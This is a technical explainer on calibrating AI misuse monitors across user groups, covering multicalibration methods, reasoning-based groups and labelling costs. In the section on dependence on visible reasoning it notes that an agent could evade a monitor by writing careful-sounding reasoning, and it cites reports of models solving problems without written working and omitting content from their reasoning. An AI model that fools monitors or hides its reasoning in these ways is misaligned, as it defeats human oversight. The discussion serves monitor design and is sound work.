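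The public tests did measure group errors, and in them MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by an average of 56% over a very large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The eleven datasets consist of census, credit, mortgage, bank marketing and medical data, and none involves misuse. The original model was always logistic regression, which cannot learn interactions between features unless someone adds them by hand, so it left many errors for MCGrad's trees to correct. Tax and colleagues suggest that MCGrad could handle text through embeddings, but they did not test this.

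The most useful features for a monitor may be ones the underlying language model never receives, such as which product a request came from. If misuse is more common in one product than another, trees that use this feature could correct the scores no matter how capable the language model is.

### When a single curve works as well

The main evidence against multicalibration post-processing comes from Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran two multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups. The two were the patching algorithm and a newer method based on a game between two learning algorithms. They also tried ordinary training alone and training followed by a single calibration curve.

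On tabular data such as census and bank records, models that were well calibrated overall usually had low group errors too. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the multicalibration algorithms reduced the worst-group error by 0.01 or less on four of the five datasets, and by 0.03 to 0.07 on the fifth, the mortgage data. The algorithms helped badly calibrated models much more, but so did isotonic regression. On medical data, the worst-group error of a naive Bayes model fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with patching and to 0.122 with isotonic regression.

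The patched scores in that medical test were not very useful. Their accuracy was 83.5%, about what a model could get by always answering no, and all the results were identical whichever model the researchers started from. Under the selected setting, all the labeled data had probably gone to patching, leaving none to train the original model.

Large models left more room for improvement. The table shows the worst-group calibration error for a classifier of toxic comments and a classifier of product reviews, measured with a smoothed version of ECE that does not use bins. The toxic-comment classifier is the closest of these tests to a misuse classifier.

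| | Toxic comments | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Patching | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Game-based method | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.032 | 0.078 |

Isotonic regression did best on toxic comments even though it ignores groups. This can happen when the groups share much of the same error, so one curve can correct all of them. Isotonic regression also fits that curve to every label, which makes it less affected by noise in small groups. Patching did much better on product reviews, which suggests the errors there differed more between groups, but it lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

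Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the amount of data. The next table uses their results for groups chosen in advance, again with the smoothed worst-group error.

| Dataset | Cases | No correction | Isotonic regression | Patching | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
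| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Travel time | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

On the two smallest datasets, no method that uses features beat isotonic regression. On the two largest, isotonic regression either didn't help or made things worse, while MCGrad removed most of the error. The datasets also differ in other ways, so size may not be the only reason.

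Few operators have this many labels, and rare misuse makes the problem worse. About 17% of the medical cases, or roughly 1,900 people, were positive. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, an operator would have to label about 19 million randomly sampled conversations to find as many positive cases.

Labels reserved for correction can't be used for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by holding out 40% of the labels, but the highest accuracy by holding out 10%. Using the same labels for both training and correction sometimes worked, but on credit data it often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.10. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, and finding good settings takes more held-out labels.

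A developer with a large pretrained monitor doesn't face quite the same trade-off, because the monitor is already trained and all the new labels, even if there are only a few hundred, can go to correction. The results still favor starting with a single curve and then checking the groups on separate labels, as Hansen and colleagues recommend. With very few true cases, Platt scaling is probably safer than isotonic regression because it has only two parameters to fit. If a large group such as one major language still has a clear error, the developer can correct that group alone, but correcting hundreds of small groups would mostly add noise.

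Cheaper labels might make more corrections possible. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* studies corrections that use weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the outcome, instead of a separate set of clean labels. In tests on artificial data with a known relationship between weak labels and true outcomes, the error in its estimates fell with the square root of the sample size. For a monitor, that relationship would be hard to determine. User reports, for example, might be reliable signs of misuse in one language but not in another.

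### Multicalibration from training alone

In theory, training can also produce multicalibration without any correction. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider all groups that a neural network with k nodes can identify from an input and its score. They prove that, for all but a limited number of values of n, a larger network with n nodes is multicalibrated for those groups if it is trained to nearly the lowest squared loss possible for its size.

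The proof builds on the one for patching. Suppose the larger network's scores f are not multicalibrated, so that some small network c detects an error:

E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))] = γ > 0

Since c is always between −1 and 1, adding γ · c to the scores lowers the squared loss by at least 2γ² − γ² = γ². A network with about k more nodes can compute these improved scores and so achieve this lower loss.

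But adding about k nodes can reduce the lowest possible loss by more than α for at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, because that loss is never more than 1 and never rises as networks get larger. At all other sizes, a network whose loss is within ε of the minimum for its size must be multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε).

For groups that a 100-node network can identify and a tolerance of 0.1, at most 10,200 sizes are unlucky, a tiny fraction of the sizes a modern network could have. But the tolerance limits the error averaged over all inputs, so a group with 1% of the traffic could still have any error. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 within such a group requires a tolerance of 0.001, and then up to 102 million sizes could be unlucky.

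The guarantee is weaker still for rare misuse. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, even a useless monitor that always outputs 0.0001 has a loss within about 0.0001 of the minimum. For a monitor that close to the minimum, the theorem guarantees a tolerance of √0.0001 = 0.01 at best, which is 100 times the base rate.

Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as "fairness comes for free". The theorem does not show that standard training methods reach the required loss, or how much data they would need. It also depends on the larger network being able to represent the correction. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on a language model's activations, and even the best logistic regression model may not be calibrated overall.

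Low overall error does not ensure low group error in practice either. In simulations by Ye and Li, random forests often predicted better overall than linear models but had larger average errors within groups. Linear regression with an indicator for each group automatically has an average error of zero for every group in its training data. When the researchers removed the indicators, the linear model's group errors grew.

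Most large pretrained monitors fall far short of the theorem's assumptions. A prompted language model was trained mainly to predict text, and a guard model was trained on prompts that may look little like an operator's traffic, so neither has minimized its loss on the labels that matter to the operator. Fine-tuning on a few hundred of those labels would not change this, because a low loss on a small sample doesn't imply a low loss on all traffic.

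The proof also suggests correcting the scores by retraining the monitor, if more labels are available. If a small auditor can predict a monitor's errors from the monitor's inputs, a slightly larger monitor could have avoided them. A developer who controls training can therefore add the auditor's features to the monitor, or more examples from the affected group to the training data, and then test the retrained monitor on newly labeled examples.

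## Choosing the groups

Multicalibration corrects errors only in the groups, or combinations of features, that a developer supplies. Choosing them is harder for text than for the census and bank records used in most multicalibration research, because a conversation has no columns for age or occupation. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues introduced multicalibration for the confidence scores of language models. To create groups, they clustered prompts with similar meanings and had a language model answer questions about each prompt.

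Their one requirement was that the system must be able to work out which groups each new input belongs to. If reviewers assign topics to a labeled sample by hand but software assigns them in live traffic, the two will sometimes disagree, so a correction learned from the reviewers' groups will apply to slightly different groups in use. It is better to use the software's topics in both places. Group membership must also be known when the system makes its decision. A classifier that screens a user's first message cannot use a group such as "conversations that later turn to explosives", and a behavior monitor that can interrupt an agent can use only the reasoning written so far.

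Some groups are also slow to compute. When Tax and colleagues timed a patching method with 1,000 groups, correcting each score took about 5 milliseconds. Having a language model answer ten questions about every input to determine its groups would usually take far longer. An operator that already sends a small share of traffic to a second, slower monitor could compute these groups only for that share, but then it could not use them to help correct the first monitor's scores.

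### Groups that matter in their own right

Some groups belong on the list for reasons unrelated to whether they help predict the outcome. An operator might need calibrated scores for conversations about biological weapons because a missed case could be catastrophic, and for every language it supports because all users should get equal treatment. It might also need them for nurses or security researchers, whose legitimate questions can look like misuse. Fedorova and colleagues call such groups externally important.

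A list like this leaves out any group that nobody thought of. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the relevant groups and had no guidelines for doing so. The right list can also change with the law or company policy. Even with a sensible list, errors that cancel out within a listed group can go unnoticed.

Grouping users by profession is also difficult because a monitor usually has no direct information about it. At most, it has a user's claim to be, for example, a nurse. "Users who say they are nurses" is a valid group, but it leaves out nurses who don't mention their job and includes people who lie about being nurses.

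### Groups found in the data

A developer who can't name the groups may still be able to list features, such as language, product and length of conversation, and let an algorithm like MCGrad form the combinations. Tax and colleagues tested whether this also protects groups chosen in advance. MCGrad, which received only the features, reduced the multicalibration error for those groups by an average of 54%, compared with 36% for a patching algorithm that received the groups themselves. But MCGrad was the best method on only five of the eleven datasets in this test, compared with ten when the test covered a huge set of automatically generated groups. A developer who cares about a particular group should therefore still check it. This approach also can't find errors that depend on something the listed features don't capture, such as whether a request is role-play.

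Clustering doesn't require a list of features. Detommaso and colleagues converted each question to an embedding, compressed it to 20 numbers, and fitted a Gaussian mixture. This model treats the data as overlapping clouds and estimates the probability that an input belongs to each. They also clustered on the confidence score, so that members of a cluster would tend to have similar scores.

Clusters often match recognizable topics. Fedorova and colleagues used a similar method on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and obtained 39 clusters. One contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 at college level. But embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so a student's question and a poisoner's question about the same toxin would probably end up in the same cluster. A rare hazard could also be lost in a larger topic, for example if a few hundred conversations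 about making a virus more contagious joined a cluster of ordinary biology questions.

With the other method, a language model answers questions such as "Does the following prompt have to do with mathematics?" People can easily understand the resulting groups and add new ones. The drawbacks are the extra computation and the labeling model's mistakes. Detommaso and colleagues corrected scores using topics a language model had assigned, then measured the remaining error on MMLU's official topics. Their best multicalibration method reduced the average squared calibration error across 16 topics from 0.091 to 0.023.

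Most of that improvement did not depend on the groups. A single two-parameter curve for all the answers reduced the error to 0.027, and the basic patching method, which used the groups, reduced it only to 0.041. The groups made the most difference for security questions, where the error was 0.024 with the best method and 0.038 with the single curve.

Groups can also come from an auditor's search for predictable errors. Groups found this way are likely to be worth correcting if the errors also appear in fresh labels. But an auditor will miss groups with few labeled examples, which may include the most serious hazards, and groups that its features can't describe. The groups it finds also reflect the weaknesses of one version of a monitor, so they may be of little use for the next version.

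### When extra groups help

Since clusters and auditors can produce any number of groups, a developer has to decide which ones to add to those that matter in their own right. Fedorova and colleagues call a set of extra groups internally important if at least one of two things happens when the developer runs the patching method on the externally important groups alone:

1. At some step, one of the extra groups offers a larger correction than the one the method makes.
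2. When the method stops, the scores are still not multicalibrated for the extra groups.

There is a proof that extra groups can lower the final Brier score only if they are internally important. If they are not, the patching method makes the same corrections with or without them, because it always chooses the largest correction available.

But internal importance doesn't guarantee an improvement. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of input, A, B and C, and a tolerance of 0.2. The developer starts with one group, which contains A and B, then adds a second group containing all inputs.

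| | True rate | Original score | Corrected with first group | Corrected with both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brier score | | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

With both groups, the largest correction moves A and C, which both score 0.2, to their average rate of 0.8. B already scores 0.8, so all three kinds now share a score, and no group on the list separates A from B. The errors that remain within each group are small enough for the method to stop, and the result is much worse than with the first group alone. A developer should therefore compare Brier scores on held-out labels before keeping extra groups.

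### Questions about written reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues expected a model's chain of thought to reveal groups that matter inside the model. Within one topic, a predictor might be too confident about answers whose reasoning expresses doubt and not confident enough about the rest. In their computer security example, the average score of 76.1% looked accurate, but accuracy was 50.0% in one subgroup (34 answers) and 90.6% in the other (53 answers). Both rates are rough because the subgroups are small, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

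In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered questions from four benchmarks, writing out its reasoning. In a separate call, it judged whether each answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" became the initial score. The researchers formed topic groups by clustering. For the reasoning groups, they wrote ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chain of thought expresses uncertainty, seriously considers more than one answer, takes back an earlier claim or checks a step in a second way.

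A larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered these questions from the chain of thought alone. It found explicit uncertainty in 7,723 of 14,609 cases and explicit certainty in only 420. The researchers then ran the patching method with different sets of groups. The table shows the resulting Brier scores on held-out questions. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA require short factual answers.

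| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21% |
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

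Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% (PopQA) to 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). On the first three benchmarks, reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both kinds together, but on PopQA, topic groups mattered more.

Correcting by reasoning group also reduced the errors within topics, even though the correction didn't use the topics. This is probably because different topics share the same kind of error. In the six MMLU topics the researchers plotted, answers with an initial score of at least 90% were right less often than predicted if the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and more often if it didn't. A single correction for expressed uncertainty could therefore help in all six.

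Reasoning groups are no substitute for defining a group for each topic that matters. On PopQA, the squared calibration error for the worst topic was 0.436 when all answers got the same correction, 0.192 with reasoning groups and 0.090 with topic groups.

The researchers replaced the ten questions with simpler features that a program can count almost instantly, namely the length of the chain of thought and the frequency of expressions such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". These features achieved about 60% of the improvement that the questions had added to topic groups on the first three benchmarks, but only about 20% on PopQA.

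Some of the remaining advantage may come from Gemma4-31B's own knowledge. It is larger than Qwen3-8B, so it might sometimes detect that an answer is wrong, and this could affect whether it marks the reasoning as, for example, leaving a conflict unresolved. Having Gemma4-31B judge the answers directly would help test this explanation.

### A test on unsafe responses

These experiments concern wrong answers, but Fedorova and colleagues also tested their method on BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labeled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B served as the misuse classifier. It reasoned about each response, then estimated the probability that the response was unsafe. The reasoning groups are therefore based on the classifier's reasoning, and the method could work even if the model that wrote the response showed none.

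The researchers added five questions about safety, including whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm and whether it distinguishes discussing a harmful activity from helping someone carry it out. The topic errors in the table are again squared calibration errors.

| Groups used for correction | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
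| None | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Topics and ten general questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and all fifteen questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| All fifteen questions only | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 |

The ten general questions barely helped, so nearly all the improvement from 0.107 to 0.102 came from the safety questions. A developer adapting the method to another kind of misuse would probably have to write new questions.

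The fifteen questions also raised the estimated error for the worst topic from 0.068 to 0.106. In ordinary probabilities, the typical error rose from about 0.26 to 0.33. The rise could be noise, because the standard errors are 0.017 and 0.023 and the worst topic may contain few of the 4,680 test responses. But if that topic were biological weapons, an operator would not want to risk this increase for a 5% lower Brier score. Even with topics alone, an error of 0.26 would be far too large for many uses.

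The BeaverTails results also don't include a comparison that applies a single correction to all responses, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.166 to 0.107 depended on grouping by topic. On the four question benchmarks, a single correction accounted for most of the improvement.

### Moving a correction to new data

Operators often want to apply a correction to inputs that differ from the labeled ones. To test whether this works, Fedorova and colleagues learned corrections on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another, in all twelve possible directions. To group by topic, they assigned each new question to the clusters from the original benchmark. These are the Brier scores for four of the directions.

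| Learned on | Tested on | No correction | Same for all | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

Topic corrections transferred reasonably well between similar benchmarks, but in three of the twelve transfer directions they made scores worse than leaving them uncorrected. A topic correction from PopQA nearly doubled the Brier score on MMLU. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one benchmark may describe another's questions poorly, whereas the questions about reasoning mean the same thing on every benchmark.

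That can't be the whole explanation, because a single correction for all answers failed almost as badly in the same directions. The larger problem was probably the difference in accuracy between the datasets. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, so a correction learned there lowers nearly every score, which makes scores far too low on MMLU, where 83% of answers are right. Corrections learned from data with more misuse than ordinary traffic would have the same base-rate problem when applied to that traffic.

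Reasoning groups transferred better between benchmarks, probably because signs of doubt accompany wrong answers on every benchmark. Adding them to topics improved the Brier score in all twelve directions, and using them without topics improved it further in eleven. However, applying the reasoning correction from PopQA to MMLU made the scores slightly worse than no correction.

### Errors in assigning groups

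Software will put some inputs in the wrong group. How much this matters depends on why the group is on the list. A group that is there to improve the scores only has to separate inputs whose scores have different errors. If Gemma4-31B often labels polite answers as uncertain but does so consistently, the group "answers that Gemma4-31B labels uncertain" can still improve the scores.

Still, better labels tend to help more. When Fedorova and colleagues used Gemma4-31B to answer the ten questions, adding reasoning groups lowered the Brier score on MMLU by 0.015. When they used the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the score fell by only 0.003. On PopQA, the choice of labeling model made almost no difference.

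For an externally important group, the operator cares about the real members. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, calculate how wrong the scores could be for a true group g if the developer can only check an assigned group ĝ. Let ε be the share of all inputs that software assigns wrongly, and let B be the monitor's Brier score. Then

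|E[g(x) · (s(x) − y)]| ≤ |E[ĝ(x) · (s(x) − y)]| + min(ε, √(ε · B))

The two averages can differ only because of wrongly assigned inputs, and each has an error of at most 1, so the difference is at most ε. The square root gives a tighter limit when the Brier score is lower than ε. The same extra term applies to their measure of multicalibration, which averages the absolute errors at each score.

This guarantee is weak for small groups. Suppose nurses write 2% of conversations, software assigns 1% of all conversations wrongly, and the scores are exactly right on average for the assigned group. With a Brier score of 0.01 or more, the extra term is 0.01. That term is an average over all inputs, so the error among nurses alone could be as large as 0.01/0.02 = 0.50. If misuse is rare and the Brier score is 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.05, which is still 500 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

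The worst case requires the monitor's errors to be concentrated on the wrongly assigned inputs. Complete concentration is unlikely, but the two kinds of error may well be related. For example, conversations that mix two languages could cause errors in both the language detector and the monitor. Using the formula also requires estimating ε from a sample whose true groups are known. Bilingual reviewers could label such a sample by language, but few operators could check their users' professions.

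Software may also fail to assign an input to any group, as it did for the clips of unidentified language in Subasi and Chudziak's audit. If an operator corrects scores by language, such inputs need their own group, or no correction will cover them.

### Dependence on visible reasoning

A monitor can't use groups based on an agent's chain of thought if it can't read that chain of thought, and some developers deliberately withhold it, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. If a correction lowered the monitor's score whenever the reasoning sounded careful, an agent could evade the monitor by writing reasoning that sounds careful.

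Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

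One of these properties is how much a model has to write down to solve a problem. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Models tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

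Fedorova and colleagues designed their method to work even when a chain of thought doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The method requires only that some visible feature of the text correlates with errors. If a model hid its uncertainty by sounding unusually confident, a question about unusual confidence could detect this. They never use the corrected scores to train the model, so the method gives it no incentive to change what it writes.

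But a correction learned from one model's reasoning can become wrong when the model changes. In the computer security example, 90.6% of answers were correct when the reasoning didn't consider several plausible answers. Suppose a new version is right just as often overall, 74.7% of the time, but no longer writes about alternatives. The old correction would give every answer a score of about 0.91, 16 percentage points too high. Relearning the correction would fix this but require newly labeled examples of the new version's reasoning.

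## How much labeled data is needed

Multicalibration takes more labels as the allowed error shrinks, and in 2026 researchers worked out how fast the number grows. The number of labels a particular monitor needs also depends on how rare misuse is, how small the groups are and how reviewers choose what to label, so it can't be calculated from the growth rate alone.

### How the cost grows

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) proves that multicalibration with a target error of ε takes about 1/ε³ labeled examples if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. The error here is the worst group's total error, weighted by traffic, as described earlier. Calibration over all traffic takes only about 1/ε² examples. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels for multicalibration and four times as many for overall calibration.

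Overall calibration needs few labels partly because a monitor that always outputs the average misuse rate is calibrated, and estimating that average to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels. Requiring calibration on a suitable list of groups rules out this constant score and forces the monitor to use many different scores. Rounding scores to about 1/ε levels causes an error of at most about ε, and estimating the true misuse rate at each level takes about 1/ε² labels, for a total of about 1/ε³.

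| Guarantee | Labels grow as | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Multicalibration, 2018 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |

These rates omit constants and logarithms. The last row comes from the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which needs about log|G| / (α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2)) labels, where α is their tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the inputs. Groups with a share below ε can be ignored because they add at most ε to the error, so setting both α and γ to about ε gives 1/ε⁷. An algorithm from 2022 reduced this to 1/ε⁴, and one from 2025 made 1/ε³ possible, but no one ruled out 1/ε² until April 2026.

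The faster algorithms produced randomized scores, so the same conversation could score 0.33 on one occasion and 0.67 on another. This makes a monitor harder to audit. Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that fixed scores can achieve the same rate.

Drawing each input's score once and keeping it can break calibration if some inputs are very common. Suppose half of all traffic is one harmless message and the other half is one jailbreak. The harmless message scores 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, while the jailbreak scores 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but fixing one score for each message creates a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method avoids this by using the labels to narrow the range of scores allowed for each input, and it narrows the range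 more for inputs that appear more often.

### Why fewer labels are not enough

The proof of the lower bound constructs a case in which a multicalibrated monitor's scores would reveal a hidden pattern that takes about 1/ε³ labels to learn. Leaving out logarithms, it works as follows:

1. Take about 1/ε equally common kinds of input, with true rates that rise from one kind to the next like a staircase. Shift each step slightly up or down, by about ε, according to a hidden pattern. Allow only patterns that differ from each other on a sizable fraction of the steps.
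2. Choose a short list of groups that can be combined to approximate any cutoff on the staircase, such as "the first 40 kinds". Because the rates only rise, any given score is too high for the kinds below some cutoff and too low for those above it. If many scores were far from the true rates, at least one group would therefore have a calibration error.
3. A multicalibrated monitor's scores must then be close to the true rates for most kinds of input. Since the possible patterns differ so much, only one of them fits these scores.
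4. Finding out whether a step is shifted up or down takes about 1/ε² labels of that kind. For 1/ε kinds, the total is about 1/ε³.

The number of groups in this construction grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so even a fairly short list of groups can require a lot of labeled data. But the proof concerns the worst case, and real traffic may require less.

A monitor needs even more labels if it has to predict several linked quantities. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that predicting k such quantities requires about 1/ε^(k+2) labels. A monitor that predicted both the average damage from an agent's action and how widely the damage varies would need about 1/ε⁴ labels.

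### Cheaper cases

If the list of groups is fixed, the number of labels needed again grows as 1/ε². Ten overlapping groups divide the inputs into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, each with its own combination of memberships. A developer can estimate the misuse rate in each cell and use it as the score for that cell's inputs, which takes about 1,024/ε² labels.

This is less than 1/ε³ only when ε is below 1/1,024, so the exception helps little with ten groups that overlap in every possible way. It helps more with ten non-overlapping languages, which make only ten cells. Either way, the method discards the monitor's own scores, so reviewers could not rank the conversations within a cell.

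The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of groups. In Noarov and Roth's result, it grows as (1/ε + log|G|)/ε². When ε is 0.05, 1/ε is 20 and the logarithm of 10,000 groups is about 9, so going from one group to 10,000 raises the total by less than half. One reason is that each labeled conversation provides information about every group it belongs to. Another is that the errors limited by ε are weighted by each group's share of traffic, so errors in small groups count for less.

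A developer could also settle for calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines overall calibration with correct averages within groups. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that this takes about 1/ε^(5/2) labels with randomized scores, a tenth of 1/ε³ when ε is 0.01. Fixed scores take more labels, about 1/ε^(8/3) for a short list of groups, and the method that achieves this rate can take exponential time.

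### When no one can list the groups

A developer can use a learning routine to search a family of groups too large to list, such as all groups that a small decision tree can define. Theorists call the routine an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle if it returns the group that best fits a set of weighted examples. The algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (October 2026) needs about d/ε³ labels, where d is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs that its groups can divide in every possible way. Earlier algorithms that use such an oracle needed at least 1/ε⁷ labels.

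An algorithm that listed the groups would need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels. If d is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, that is 11 million labels, compared with 1 billion using the routine. When d is at least about 1/ε, no algorithm that makes a manageable number of calls to the routine can avoid needing these extra labels in the worst case. But the worst-case families depend on parameters hidden from the learner, so the result doesn't prove that decision trees in particular need this many labels.

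Checking a finished monitor takes fewer labels but can take far more computation. For a monitor with m score levels, about (d + m)/ε² labels are enough, but the method makes 2^m calls to the routine. That is a feasible 1,024 calls for ten levels, but over a billion for thirty. If the monitor has many score levels, an auditor can get a rougher estimate, within a factor of about √m, from fewer than 4m calls.

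### Labeling costs when misuse is rare

Worst-case formulas are a poor guide to the actual cost of labeling rare misuse. Suppose an operator wants to estimate a misuse rate p of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, or 0.0001. The standard error from n random labels is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

so the operator needs about 100,000 labels. A rate of 1/ε² would suggest 100 million, but labels vary little when nearly all of them are "harmless".

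The 100,000 conversations should contain about 100 true cases. Estimating a low rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about 100 true cases, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take a million labels. If a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation, 100,000 labels take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Having three people judge each conversation would triple the hours.

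Random sampling requires more labels when a group is small. Getting 500 labels from a group with 1% of the traffic takes about 50,000 random labels, or 500 if the operator samples only from that group. But if 1 in 1,000 of the group's conversations involves misuse, those 500 would probably contain none. Estimating the group's misuse rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 100,000 labels from within the group, or 10 million random ones.

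Operators can reduce these numbers by sampling high-scoring inputs more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to content that violates its policies. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. Each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance so that the extra high-risk items don't bias the estimate. In three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest still typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

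Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimates worse, because a violation with a low score is then rarely selected and gets a very large weight when it is. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as this narrower one.

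Sampling by score suits calibration particularly well because calibration is measured separately at each score. If an operator selects conversations to label using only group and score, the observed misuse rate for each combination of the two is unbiased without reweighting. The operator can therefore label more conversations near the threshold, where errors affect decisions most.

### Reviewers who see only flagged traffic

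Many labels come from reviewers who look only at what a monitor has flagged. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart emergencies from electrocardiograms, describes the general problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

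In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor flagged 10,089, including 90 of the 100 cases of misuse. Reviewers who read all the flagged conversations would learn exactly how often a flag is right, but nothing about the 10 missed cases. Suppose they also read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find no misuse, which is the most likely result. That result would still be consistent with up to about 300 missed cases, so the miss rate could be from zero to 77%.

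Selective labels can also distort calibration among the flagged conversations. If reviewers prioritize conversations that other users have reported, the conversations they label at a score of 0.3 will probably contain more misuse than the unlabeled ones at that score. A correction based on these labels would make the scores too high. The electrocardiogram study has the same problem, because doctors decide whom to test partly based on information the model doesn't receive.

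Errors can persist for a whole group in this way. If a monitor misses most misuse in Hindi, reviewers will see few Hindi cases, and their labels will contain little evidence of the problem. The only direct way to detect such errors is to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged conversations, with extra ones from languages the monitor may handle poorly.

### Confirmed misuse and unlabeled traffic

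An operator may have a collection of confirmed misuse and a huge log of unlabeled conversations. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (May 2026) shows how to measure calibration within groups from these two sources, without any examples confirmed to be harmless. For a group g and a range of scores B, the difference between the true cases and the total predicted by the scores, as a share of all traffic, is

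π · Pr(x in g, s(x) in B | true case) − E[s(x) · 1(x in g, s(x) in B)]

where π is the overall misuse rate and the last factor is 1 for inputs in the group and score range, and 0 for others. Confirmed cases supply the probability in the first term, and unlabeled traffic supplies the second term.

For example, suppose 0.1% of conversations are misuse, and 10% of conversations but 20% of confirmed misuse cases are in Korean. The misuse rate in Korean is then 0.1% × 0.20/0.10 = 0.2%. If the monitor's average score in Korean is 0.1%, it is half the actual rate. With 400 confirmed cases, the estimated Korean share would have a standard error of 2 percentage points, a tenth of its value. Measuring the Korean rate that precisely by random sampling would take labeling about 50,000 Korean conversations.

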